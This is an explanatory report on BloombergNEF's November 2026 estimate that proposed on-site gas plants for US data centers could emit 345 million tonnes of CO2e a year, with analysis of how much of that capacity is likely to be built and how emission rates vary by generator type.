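# The climate impact of planned on-site gas power for AI data centers: BloombergNEF's November 2026 estimate

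## What BloombergNEF found in November 2026

Data centers house the servers behind websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI). They use a great deal of electricity, and most buy it from the public grid. Since the beginning of 2025, a growing number of developers, mainly in the United States, have planned on-site gas power, which means generating their own electricity by burning natural gas in a power plant next to the servers. The industry also calls this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter, or off-grid power if the site has no grid connection.

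On 11 November 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF published a count of these plans. It found 181 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired capacity proposed alongside data centers worldwide, about 165 GW of it in the United States. It estimated that the US plants would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year "if all announced projects are built".

The estimate appears in *Powering the Data Center Boom: How Grid Policy Can Deliver Clean Power Faster* (2026), a report by BloombergNEF, which studies energy markets and belongs to the financial data and news company Bloomberg LP. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charitable organisation of the company's founder, Michael Bloomberg, commissioned the report. Most of its 75 pages compare the rules by which 17 markets decide which data centers get a grid connection, and when. About eight pages near the front cover on-site power to show why those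 rules matter, since a developer who gets a connection quickly has less need of a gas plant. The figures are therefore part of a case for faster connections, though that alone is no reason to distrust them.

The 181 GW is announced capacity, the combined maximum output of every publicly proposed plant. These proposals are at very different stages, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). BloombergNEF offers the figure as an indication of scale and does not forecast that developers will finish every plant. The figure covers all kinds of data centers, so some of these plants would power ordinary cloud computing. AI is the largest single use, and BloombergNEF expects training and running AI models to take more than half of US data center capacity.

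BloombergNEF writes that the US plants would "boost emissions" by an amount equal to 10% of what the US power sector emitted in 2025. The 10% refers to what the plants would emit beyond the emissions from drawing the same electricity from the grid. BloombergNEF puts that difference at 152 million tonnes a year, about a tenth of the roughly 1,485 million tonnes the sector emitted in 2025. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime), in ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), misread the figure to mean that 345 million tonnes is 10% of the sector's emissions, when it is roughly 23%.

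### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and CO2-equivalent

A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a building uses it. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor and can supply around 750,000 US homes, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?*. The US proposals are therefore equivalent to about 165 reactors, and the country operates fewer than 100.

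Energy is the amount of electricity a plant delivers over time, usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh) for whole countries or industries. A one-gigawatt plant running for an hour produces one gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a one-gigawatt plant running nonstop produces 8.76 TWh a year.

No plant runs without pause. Its capacity factor is the electricity it produces in a year divided by what it would have produced at full output all year. So:

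energy per year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × capacity factor

The capacity factor matters a great deal because a plant's emissions depend almost entirely on how much gas it burns, rather than on its capacity. In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, a Bloomberg News analysis from August, Day and Chediak (2026) used capacity factors from 60%, which they give as the industry average, to 100%, for plants that run around the clock. At those rates, 165 GW of plants would produce about 870 to 1,450 TWh a year.

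BloombergNEF expects the world's data centers to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of global electricity demand. That is almost four times the present level, according to its press release, *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), so the present level must be around 600 TWh. Assuming 100% rather than 60% for the US gas plants alone changes the result by about as much electricity as all the world's data centers now use.

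If developers built all 181 GW of the announced capacity, the plants would supply between 40% and two-thirds of the electricity that BloombergNEF expects the world's data centers to need in 2035. Few people expect private gas plants to supply that large a share.

Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) expresses an amount of greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a set period, usually 100 years. Burning natural gas releases carbon dioxide, while any gas that escapes unburned is mostly methane. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane from fossil fuel counts as about 30 tonnes of CO2e.

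A data center connected to the grid draws electricity from many kinds of power plants. In the United States, nuclear and renewable sources supply about 40% of grid electricity, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. A data center with its own gas plant gets all of its electricity from gas. This is why BloombergNEF considers on-site gas more polluting than grid power in the markets where developers are choosing it.

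### Why developers build their own plants

Developers are planning on-site gas power mostly because they don't want to wait for a grid connection. When a developer requests one, planners have to study how the new load would affect the network and which upgrades it would require, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers. Then somebody has to build the upgrades. The whole process can now take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by Cleanview, which tracks US power and data center projects.

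BloombergNEF's own figures show the backlog. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), published in July, estimated that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a single year. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the list of announced US data centers grew by 101 GW.

Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by building a private gas plant. They can get permits for a behind-the-meter project and build it without approval from the utility or the system operator, the body that keeps the regional grid stable. A private plant generally costs more than a grid connection, but Musfika Mishi, an associate at BloombergNEF, told *MIT Technology Review* that speed is the biggest motivator.

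On-site power can make economic sense even when it costs more than grid power, because leaving chips idle can cost more still. Suppose a campus draws one gigawatt all year and pays $50 more per megawatt-hour for on-site power than for grid power. The extra cost is about $440 million a year. If the campus holds $20 billion worth of chips that will be obsolete in five years, each year they sit idle wastes $4 billion, before counting lost revenue. These round numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of nine before waiting for the grid became cheaper. In reality, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together invest $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*.

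BloombergNEF gives two reasons why renewables have played very little part so far. Solar and wind farms need much more land than a gas plant of the same output, and they are less dispatchable, meaning operators cannot turn them up on demand. Both limits are serious for a data center that runs day and night with no grid to fall back on. David Pomerantz, who directs the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog that promotes renewables, told Day and Chediak that developers are "sort of agnostic" about whether their power is clean or dirty, as long as they get it quickly.

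Something similar is happening on a smaller scale in Britain. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported in July 2026 that the queue of customers waiting to draw power from the electricity grid had grown from 41 GW to 125 GW in seven months, with data centers making up about 73 GW of it. Great Britain's peak electricity demand the previous winter was 45 GW. A connection to the gas network typically takes between six months and two years. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) compared these figures in *Pipe dream* and thought a developer in a hurry would obviously choose the gas network.

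Many developers describe their plants as a bridge until they get a grid connection. BloombergNEF thinks the economics may well favour keeping the plants running after that.

On-site gas power for data centers was rare until recently. The AI company xAI used dozens of gas turbines at its campus in Memphis, Tennessee, from 2024, some of them without permits, and is still in legal disputes over them. Other companies have since followed on a much larger scale. In West Texas, Chevron is building a gas plant to power a Microsoft data center complex, and about 30 miles to the east, Amazon is developing an 8,000-acre site with its own gas generation. Those two plants alone could produce more than 10 GW, enough to power New York City on a hot summer day.

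### How the count grew

BloombergNEF published totals of 114 GW in March 2026, 126 GW in August and 181 GW in November. These totals do not all cover the same territory, so they can't all be compared directly.

BloombergNEF's March figure of 114 GW is global. It covers 115 planned projects found in permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90% of the projects were in the United States. Only 2 GW of on-site gas was then operating at data centers worldwide, and developers were building about 7.5 GW more.

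The August figure appears to be for the United States alone. Day and Chediak describe 99 proposed plants in 22 states, more than a third in Texas, and mention none abroad. The figure is also very close to the 124 GW that BloombergNEF had given a month earlier in its outlook for US data centers. The November total of 181 GW is global again.

| Published in 2026 | BloombergNEF's total | Area covered | US capacity |
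|---|---|---|---|
| March | 114 GW | World | roughly 100 GW |
| July | 124 GW | United States | 124 GW |
| August | 126 GW | United States | 126 GW |
| November | 181 GW | World | 165 GW |

The US entry for March is an estimate. It assumes that US projects had the same share of the capacity as of the number of projects listed, but they may have been larger than average.

Planned on-site gas capacity in the United States rose 31% in three months, from 126 GW in August to 165 GW in November. Comparing the August figure with November's global total of 181 GW overstates the rise at 44%, because that total includes 16 GW outside the United States. The global total grew 59% in the eight months to November.

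That is still very fast, and growth seems to have sped up. US capacity grew by about 25 GW in the five months from March to August, then by 39 GW in the next three. These rates are uncertain because the researchers' lists were not closed on their publication dates, and the total can rise when researchers find an older proposal or a developer enlarges one. There is some sign that developers enlarged projects between March and August. The March list had about 100 US projects and the August list had 99 US plants, so nearly all of the growth came from greater capacity per entry, unless BloombergNEF changed what it counts as one entry.

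Other trackers found the same trend. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 US data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, that planned to build their own power sources. By late July, the total was 59 data centers and about 90 GW, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). These totals measure the capacity of the data centers and include power sources other than gas, so they are not exactly comparable with BloombergNEF's. *MIT Technology Review* counted gas plants specifically, and as of October had found more than 100 in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 115 GW.

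The two US totals were published within two weeks of each other but differ by about 50 GW. A month of new announcements could hardly explain that gap. More likely, the two counts use different standards for how firm a proposal must be to be included.

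## How much of the planned capacity is likely to be built

Developers are so far running or building about an eighth of the 165 GW that BloombergNEF counts in the United States. In November 2026, 4.9 GW of on-site gas power was operating at US data centers and 15.8 GW was under construction. These Cleanview figures come from Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The rest of the 165 GW consists of announcements, permits and orders. Much of that remainder will probably never be built, because since 2000 developers have finished only about three in ten of the gas plants they proposed in the United States.

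### The stages of a project

A project moves from announcement to permit, equipment order, construction and operation, though some developers order generators before they have a permit.

In June 2026, 60% of the roughly 90 GW on Cleanview's list had not moved past the announcement stage. Announcing a plant costs almost nothing, and a company can do it without a customer for the site. Some companies promote several sites when they mean to build on only one.

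The main permit for a gas plant is the air permit, in which a state or local agency limits the plant's pollution. Applying takes engineering work, and applications often name the turbine models the developer wants. Getting the permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. A permit doesn't oblige the developer to build, and about 36% of the capacity in Cleanview's June data had a permit but no visible construction.

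An equipment order is better evidence, because the buyer has to put down a deposit, but it doesn't guarantee that the project will be built. Holbrook and colleagues report that a resale market is emerging for turbines ordered for failed projects. These failures hurt investors but make less difference to the climate, because whoever buys the turbine will probably burn gas in it somewhere else.

Construction is the strongest sign, short of a working plant, that planned capacity will be built, but trackers define it differently. Cleanview checked its June list against satellite images and found only 1.1 GW of generating equipment under construction. The same report gives 7.8 GW as "under construction" and possibly due in 2027, but that figure includes sites where crews are building the data center and have not started on the power plant. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More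 Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it 4 or 5 GW. A month later the published figure was 15.8 GW. Developers are unlikely to have broken ground on 11 GW in a month, so the later figure probably uses a looser definition.

Even an operating plant may not deliver its full capacity. Latitude Media reported in July that two of the most advanced gas-powered campuses, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had performance problems after they switched on.

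### Why the counts differ

Published totals for planned capacity in the United States range from about 90 GW to 189 GW. Some of the difference is growth over the year, but most comes from what each researcher chose to include.

| Count (2026) | What it covers | Planned | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, June | 59 data centers planning their own power, mostly from gas | about 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
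| Cleanview, August | about 60 data centers planning their own power | 97 GW | not given | about 2 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, August | gas plants built mainly to serve data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | not given |
| *MIT Technology Review*, October and November | more than 100 on-site gas plants | over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| BloombergNEF, November | on-site gas plants | 165 GW | not given | not given |

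The 97 GW figure is Cleanview's, reported in an AFP story that New Vision published, *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). The 115 GW figure probably comes from Cleanview too, since its new tracker, launched in October, also covers just over 100 gas plants.

Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that catalogues fossil-fuel projects worldwide, has the largest total because it has the widest scope. Its count (Martos 2026) includes behind-the-meter plants and "dedicated" plants, which have a data center as their main customer but need not be behind the meter. BloombergNEF's list includes only plants that share a site with the data center. Global Energy Monitor also publishes a figure of 378 GW for all gas plants in development in the United States, including ordinary utility plants. About half of that capacity is for data centers.

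The 50 GW gap between BloombergNEF's total and the 115 GW may reflect how each researcher counts campuses that developers plan to build in phases, as well as different standards for how firm a proposal must be. Joule Capital Partners wants 12 GW at its Utah campus by 2032 and has ordered engines for 4 GW. Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas could reach 17 GW, including 4.5 GW of nuclear reactors, but its first phase is 2 GW of gas. Project Jade in Wyoming is a 2.7 GW campus with approval for up to 10 GW. Counting the final size of these three campuses, minus the reactors, instead of only their first phases would add about 25 GW, or half of the gap.

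A stricter definition gives a much smaller total. Occam Edge, an infrastructure risk analysis firm, counts only projects where on-site power is the primary supply. As of July it had found 12, totaling 10.6 GW, according to Axios. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an environmental watchdog group, found 74 planned gas plants that would connect directly to data centers, compared with the 99 that BloombergNEF had in August.

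BloombergNEF's estimate of 345 million tonnes excludes gas plants that feed the public grid. *US gas plant plans jump 44% in just 8 months* (Lewis, 2026) reports that developers had told the federal government of plans for 60.4 GW of these plants by the end of 2030. Data centers are driving much of that growth as well.

### What stops projects

Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* gives the best available base rate. Of the gas plants proposed in the United States between 2000 and 2023, 31% reached commercial operation. The rate was lower in the Southeast (28%) and the West (18%), where one might expect steadier planning because utilities have monopolies.

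Michael Thomas, Cleanview's founder, expects 20% to 25% of all planned US gas capacity to start operating, below the historical average of 30%, because so much of it depends on uncertain data center projects, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). If 30% of the half of the pipeline unrelated to data centers starts operating, his forecast implies that only 10% to 20% of the data center half will. The plants that Cleanview now lists as operating or under construction already equal about 11% of Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW. The low end of the forecast therefore looks too low, since it would leave room for almost nothing more.

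The base rate has other weaknesses. It counts plants rather than gigawatts, and a 7 GW plant is presumably harder to finish than a small one. Most of the older plants also needed a grid connection, which on-site plants can do without.

Turbine supply is the most obvious obstacle. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, supply more than 75% of the gas projects that have named a turbine maker, and their order backlogs run through 2030, according to OK Energy Today's *U.S. now leads world for new gas power development* (2026). Some customers must wait until the early 2030s for the largest and most efficient models. Martos found that more than half of the projects for data centers have not named a manufacturer and nearly a quarter have no start year. A developer who is not already in the queue is unlikely to get a large turbine this decade.

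Money is a bigger problem for many developers. Holbrook and colleagues report that lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer, customers want a believable timetable, and developers can't offer one without money for equipment deposits. Connecting to the grid used to require only a few million dollars up front, while a power plant for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $5 billion.

Fermi America describes Project Matador as under construction on its website, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The company had not signed a tenant, and without one it could not raise the money to build. Homer City in Pennsylvania, one of the country's largest single-site projects at 4.5 GW, also had no main tenant by June, though its first turbines were expected.

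BloombergNEF also found in July that 52 of the 100 largest US data center projects came from companies that had never built a data center. The typical large project at the end of 2025 was 8.7 times the size of anything its developer had finished, up from 2.1 times in early 2015. Mark Daly, who co-wrote that forecast, told Latitude Media that even the historical build rates it uses could be "too generous".

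Nobody knows how much of the pipeline is duplicate or purely speculative, but requests for grid power in Ohio give a rough indication. A utility there introduced a tariff that makes new data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for 12 years, whether they use it or not. Once applicants had to commit money, requests fell by more than half, from over 30 GW to 13 GW. Developers of on-site plants may be more serious than those applicants, or less, but they can announce a gas plant without making such a commitment. About 50 GW of the 124 GW in BloombergNEF's July list had no timeline, and the firm called those projects speculative.

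Local opposition and permit disputes have delayed even projects with rich customers. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW plant at a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, and the decision could delay the project by years. Its developers had already switched from turbines to fuel cells, partly because residents objected. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide, but they still need the pipeline. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant, and most of its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft depends on that plant.

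State governments have begun to intervene too. In July, New York enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centers, lasting up to a year. By then 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans, and nearly half of the bills had failed. Day and Chediak reported in August that Governor Greg Abbott had announced a pause in Texas. That would matter much more, since 77 GW of the 189 GW in Global Energy Monitor's count is there. A pause of a few months would only delay plants, but a long one could push some developers into other states or out of the market.

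Projects planned for the 2030s are the least certain. Gregory Gangelhoff, a director at the consultancy E3, told S&P Global that more power is clearly useful for the next three years, but that demand and supply are very hard to predict after 2030. Gangelhoff expects companies to hesitate over plants that would open five or six years from now.

### What could make the completion rate higher

Developers have gotten around the turbine backlog by buying reciprocating engines and aeroderivative turbines, which factories can make much faster than large turbines. Reciprocating engines use pistons, like a car or truck engine, and a site can run hundreds of them side by side. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines. Only one project in Cleanview's June report planned to use heavy-duty turbines. According to Martos, the engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripled in the first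 half of 2026, to 45 GW.

Small machines can also arrive in batches, so a site can start generating power before all of them are delivered. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. One of them is Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that had never sold a power generator before it took a $1.25 billion order. Some of these projects will run into problems. Caterpillar has orders from just two campuses for 6 GW of its roughly 2 MW engines, or about 3,000 units, and nobody has run them at close to that scale.

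The strongest evidence for a high completion rate is the volume of orders. Holbrook and colleagues track 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026, and exclude projects that have only been announced. In its June report, Cleanview could match only about 27 GW of installed or permitted equipment to manufacturers. Some orders came after that report, and others may be for projects that have not applied for permits, but outsiders can't check the 75 GW figure because most of the underlying data is available only to paying clients. If the figure is right, developers have ordered equipment equal to about 45% of BloombergNEF's total.

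They can also afford the extra cost. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, enough to cover a $5 billion power plant in under three weeks. Cleanview's figure is much lower, at $10 billion to $12 billion a year, close to what Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius. At that rate, covering the plant would take about half a year. With this much revenue, an expensive engine or a delayed permit may not stop a project that has a tenant.

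Large companies are also signing up as tenants. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had leased more than 10 GW of on-site power between them. Amazon's 7.5 GW plant in Texas had air permits by January, and by August the company had construction permits and crews were clearing the land.

Construction has lately run ahead of expectations. In June, Cleanview expected about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The 4.9 GW reported in November nearly equals the low estimate for 2027, more than a year early. Some of the difference may come from more thorough tracking, because Cleanview has added little-noticed plants, including a large one in West Jordan, Utah, that began operating with almost no media coverage.

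### Emissions if developers build only part of the pipeline

BloombergNEF's estimate of 345 million tonnes for 165 GW works out at about 2.1 million tonnes of CO2e a year per gigawatt. Multiplying that ratio by a smaller capacity gives a rough figure for a smaller build-out. The 20.7 GW now operating or under construction would emit:

20.7 GW × 2.1 million tonnes per GW ≈ 43 million tonnes a year

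If developers built half of the pipeline, or 82.5 GW, emissions would be about 173 million tonnes. The table shows this case and others. All the emission figures are the author's calculations, not BloombergNEF forecasts.

| Case | Capacity | Total emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating in November 2026 | 4.9 GW | 10 million tonnes |
| Operating or under construction | 20.7 GW | 43 million tonnes |
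| One-fifth of the pipeline | 33 GW | 69 million tonnes |
| On-site gas needed for BloombergNEF's data center forecast | 48 GW | 100 million tonnes |
| Historical completion rate of 31% | 51 GW | 107 million tonnes |
| All binding orders reported by SemiAnalysis | 75 GW | 157 million tonnes |
| Half of the pipeline | 82.5 GW | 173 million tonnes |
| The whole pipeline | 165 GW | 345 million tonnes |

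The 48 GW comes from BloombergNEF's July outlook, which forecasts 194 GW of US data centers by 2035. If the grid never connects more than 10 GW of them in a year, on-site gas has to supply 48 GW for that forecast to come true. A different method, applying the 31% historical completion rate, gives a result only 3 GW away. The agreement is partly luck, because the 31% rate would give a different result for a pipeline of another size, but it makes about 50 GW a reasonable central guess for 2035. Total emissions would then be about 100 million tonnes a year, less than a third of the headline figure.

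The capacity built could easily be 30 GW or 80 GW. A fall in demand for AI computing would leave many sites without tenants. Binding orders for 75 GW, however, would make a build-out of only 50 GW unlikely unless buyers resold or canceled many of them.

These cases also assume that the finished plants will resemble the pipeline as a whole, but they may not. If the turbine shortage determines which projects get built, engines and small turbines will make up a larger share of the finished plants than of the proposals. Most of these machines burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant, so 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt could be too low.

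## Emissions per unit of electricity from on-site gas plants

A developer's choice of generator can change emissions per unit of electricity by two-thirds. Simple-cycle turbines, which developers have chosen most often, waste their exhaust heat and so burn far more gas than the combined-cycle plants that utilities prefer. Reciprocating engines burn less gas than simple-cycle turbines but have a slightly larger climate impact because some of the methane in their fuel escapes unburned.

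### How burning gas becomes an emission rate

An emission rate is the number of kilograms of carbon dioxide or CO2e that a plant releases for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity it produces. For a gas plant, the carbon dioxide part is simple to calculate:

carbon dioxide per MWh = carbon dioxide per unit of heat × heat needed per MWh

Burning natural gas produces about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat released. This amount hardly varies between machines because it depends on the chemistry of the fuel.

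The heat needed per MWh, which engineers call the heat rate, depends on the machine. One MWh of electricity contains the same energy as 3.4 million Btu of heat, so a machine that wasted nothing would burn 3.4 million Btu of gas to produce it. Real machines burn roughly two to three times as much. A very efficient combined-cycle plant needs about 6.3 million Btu:

6.3 million Btu × 53 kg per million Btu ≈ 334 kg per MWh

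A small simple-cycle turbine can need 10.6 million Btu:

10.6 million Btu × 53 kg per million Btu ≈ 562 kg per MWh

The turbine burns 68% more gas for the same electricity and releases 68% more carbon dioxide.

Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, give combined-cycle plants an efficiency of over 60%, whereas a heat rate of 6.3 million Btu per MWh is equivalent to 54%. Both figures can be right, because manufacturers usually don't count the heat that leaves with water vapor in the exhaust as part of the fuel's energy. Mixing the two conventions makes the calculated emission rate wrong by about 10%.

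Heat rates on data sheets also assume ideal conditions, typically full output. Pandey and colleagues warn that efficiency drops substantially below half output. An off-grid site needs spare generators, and operators may run all the generators at partial output so that the others can take over immediately if one fails, in which case the site burns more gas per MWh than the data-sheet figure.

### The machines developers are buying

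Gas turbines compress air, burn gas in it and use the hot exhaust to spin blades. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust then goes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant first uses its heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it burns less gas per unit of electricity. According to Power Magazine, combined-cycle plants are the most economical long-term way to run a data center on gas, because the servers run day and night and the plant saves fuel the whole time.

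Developers mostly aren't building large combined-cycle plants, because they take too long. Enverus, an energy data company, estimates that these plants take up to 80 months to start commercial operation, while engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines can start in about 18 to 24 months. Pandey and colleagues found that the supplier with free production slots and a believable delivery date tends to win the order, regardless of the machine's other qualities.

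The best figures on which technologies developers have chosen come from Cleanview's tracker. In *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) used them to estimate each technology's share of planned capacity. Simple-cycle turbines make up about 46%, reciprocating engines 34% and fuel cells 14%. The technology is unclear for another 6%, and almost none of the capacity is from on-site combined-cycle plants.

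The simple-cycle turbines are mostly small. Crusoe, which is developing OpenAI's campus in Abilene, ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines totaling nearly 1 GW from GE Vernova, according to Cleanview. Developers could add steam turbines to such turbines, but Pandey and colleagues note that start-up would then take 30 to 60 minutes instead of 5 to 10.

Reciprocating engines are smaller still. VoltaGrid, which supplies gas generators, plans to install 620 of them for Oracle's data centers in Texas, and Meta's site in El Paso will have 813 generators of 450 kilowatts each. Engines lose less efficiency than turbines when running at 50% to 80% of full output, which is an advantage at sites that keep many machines running below capacity. Engines' share of planned capacity may well grow while turbines remain scarce.

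Fuel cells need about as little gas as a combined-cycle plant. They made up 14% of the roughly 27 GW of equipment that Cleanview had matched to manufacturers, or a little under 4 GW. Most of that is in two projects, Project Jupiter in New Mexico (2.45 GW) and Project Jade in Wyoming (0.9 GW). Without Project Jupiter, which still lacks an approved gas pipeline, the fuel cell share would be about 5%.

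These shares are rough because equipment has been identified for only about 30% of planned capacity. In February, Cleanview had found equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects then on its list. Since the 30% is a share of capacity rather than of projects, the projects without identified equipment are probably the largest ones. Their developers might wait for combined-cycle turbines, which would lower the average emission rate, or buy thousands more engines.

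Other sources also disagree somewhat about how many plants will be combined-cycle. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review* expects few of the planned plants to be. Enverus forecasts that engines, fuel cells and small and medium turbines will make up 61% of new gas capacity behind the meter at industrial sites, mainly data centers. The other 39% is presumably large turbines, some of which could be in combined-cycle plants. If so, Hausfather's mix is a little too dirty for plants that open in the 2030s, though it probably describes the next few years well.

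### Hausfather's comparison with grid power

Hausfather added up each technology's emissions from the gas well to the data center. The generator's carbon dioxide emissions come from heat rates on manufacturers' data sheets for the models in Cleanview's tracker. For upstream methane, which leaks from wells, processing plants and pipelines before the gas reaches the site, Hausfather used 2.3% of production, a national average that Alvarez and colleagues published in 2018. For engines, Hausfather also counted slip, the methane that passes through the cylinders unburned. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a slip of about 2.8% of the methane entering a lean-burn engine, the common type that mixes its gas with extra air.

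The comparison figures are 2023 averages for the United States and for two regional grids where many data centers are planned, ERCOT (most of Texas) and PJM (New Jersey to Illinois). They account for gas leaks associated with grid power, methane from coal mines and the 3% of electricity lost in transmission. Counting methane only for on-site gas would have exaggerated the difference between it and the grid.

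The estimate is about 740 kg of CO2e per MWh for engines and about 705 kg for simple-cycle turbines. These figures are 63% to 80% higher than for average grid power, depending on the machine and the grid, which implies a grid average of roughly 410 to 430 kg per MWh.

Engines and turbines emit 31% to 63% more carbon dioxide per MWh than the grid, because they turn so little of the gas's energy into electricity. Including methane widens the gap by 70 to 190 kg per MWh.

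Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants emit about 440 to 475 kg of CO2e per MWh, only 7% to 10% more than the US grid average. A developer who could get either one would avoid most of the extra emissions from on-site gas, at least compared with today's grid.

The table breaks these results down. Only the shares and the totals over 100 years come from Hausfather. The author estimated the other two columns from Hausfather's leakage rates and the heat rates that best reproduce the totals.

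| Generator | Share of planned capacity | Carbon dioxide alone (kg per MWh) | With methane, over 100 years (kg CO2e per MWh) | With methane, over 20 years (kg CO2e per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 46% | 560 | 705 | 950 |
| Reciprocating engine | 34% | 470 | 740 | 1,200 |
| Fuel cell | 14% | 350 to 380 | 440 to 475 | 600 to 640 |
| On-site combined-cycle plant | almost none | 350 to 380 | 440 to 475 | 600 to 640 |
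| Average, weighted by share | | 500 | 680 | 990 |

Whether engines or turbines emit more per MWh depends on methane slip. An engine with no slip would emit about 610 kg of CO2e per MWh, well below a simple-cycle turbine. Their emissions are equal at a slip of about 2%, not far below the 2.8% that Hausfather assumed. The EPA wrote its factor for the oil and gas industry, where engines often drive compressors, and a new engine designed to generate electricity could have lower or higher slip. Slip also tends to rise when an engine runs at partial output, which could cancel some of the engine's efficiency advantage at that output. Measurements at operating data centers would be the best way to settle this.

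The rate for simple-cycle turbines is uncertain too. Day and Chediak estimated that 126 GW of plants running at 60% of capacity would emit 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Those plants would produce about 662 TWh, which implies 480 kg per MWh. That rate is meant to describe a typical simple-cycle generator, but it is about 15% below the 560 kg that fits Hausfather's result. The best aeroderivative turbines can get down to 480 kg, but cheaper industrial turbines often emit more.

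### How the result changes by region

Hausfather repeated the comparison for seven regions where developers are planning off-grid data centers. For each region, he used the local grid's 2025 average, including imported electricity, and a leakage rate from aircraft and satellite surveys of the gas field most likely to supply the region.

In six of the seven regions, engines and simple-cycle turbines emit 36% to 95% more than the local grid. The range is wide because regions differ in their mix of coal, gas and clean power and in how much their gas fields leak. Many off-grid projects are close to gas fields with high leakage, so Hausfather thinks that using the national average leakage rate of 2.3% understates emissions from on-site gas.

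The exception is Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal still generates nearly 60% of grid electricity. On-site engines and turbines there emit about as much per unit of electricity as the average grid supply, but 55% to 64% more than a new combined-cycle plant on the same grid would. Large new customers can delay the closure of coal plants, so connecting a data center to the grid in Cheyenne could cause more emissions per unit of electricity than the grid average.

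Project Jade, also in Wyoming, plans to use fuel cells. These emit about as much per unit of electricity as a combined-cycle plant, so the project's electricity would probably be considerably cleaner than the average from Cheyenne's grid.

### Methane leakage and the choice of warming period

Small leaks add substantially to the climate impact of gas power because methane warms the planet much more than the carbon dioxide produced by burning it. Burning a kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kg of carbon dioxide, while leaking it counts as about 30 kg of CO2e over 100 years, 11 times as much. Upstream leakage of 2.3% therefore adds about a quarter to the climate impact of burning the gas. For a simple-cycle turbine, each extra percentage point of leakage adds roughly 60 kg of CO2e per MWh.

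The factor of 30 compares the warming from methane and carbon dioxide over 100 years. Methane lasts only about 10 to 12 years in the atmosphere, according to Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks emissions worldwide, while much of the carbon dioxide from a power plant stays for centuries. The 100-year figure therefore averages methane's strong early warming with many decades in which most of the methane is gone. A tonne of methane causes more than 80 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide when measured over 20 years, because that period leaves out most of those later decades.

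The choice of period affects only the rate used to convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent, not how much gas escapes or how much warming it causes in any given year. Switching from a 100-year to a 20-year period raises a simple-cycle turbine's emissions from 705 to about 950 kg of CO2e per MWh. An engine's emissions rise more, from 740 to about 1,200 kg, because methane leaks both upstream and on site. An engine's emissions are therefore 5% higher than a turbine's over 100 years and more than 25% higher over 20. The grid's figure also rises, since it includes methane from gas and coal.

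Hausfather's totals fit a 100-year basis. On a 20-year basis, a total of 705 kg would require a simple-cycle turbine that no manufacturer makes, one nearly as efficient as some combined-cycle plants.

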